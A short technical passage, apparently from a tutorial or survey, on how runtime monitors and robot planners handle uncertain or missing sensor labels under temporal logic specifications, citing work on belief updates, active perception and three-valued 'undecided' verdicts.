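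If the red squares don't move, it makes more sense to keep a probability for each square than to treat every reading as new evidence about the episode. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025), a robot updates its belief about the labels of nearby places as its sensors gather data. An agent can also take some actions only to gather information, as in *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025), for instance about whether its behaviour so far complies with the formula.

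A label can also be missing. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) points out that a standard monitor doesn't distinguish a missing value from false, so under F *red* the agent looks safe when its camera breaks. The monitor should instead track both possible values and report "undecided" if they lead to different verdicts. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) lets the designer add known facts about the system to narrow the possibilities. For example, if the agent moves one square per step and was three squares from the nearest red one when the camera failed, it can't have entered a red square during the next two steps.
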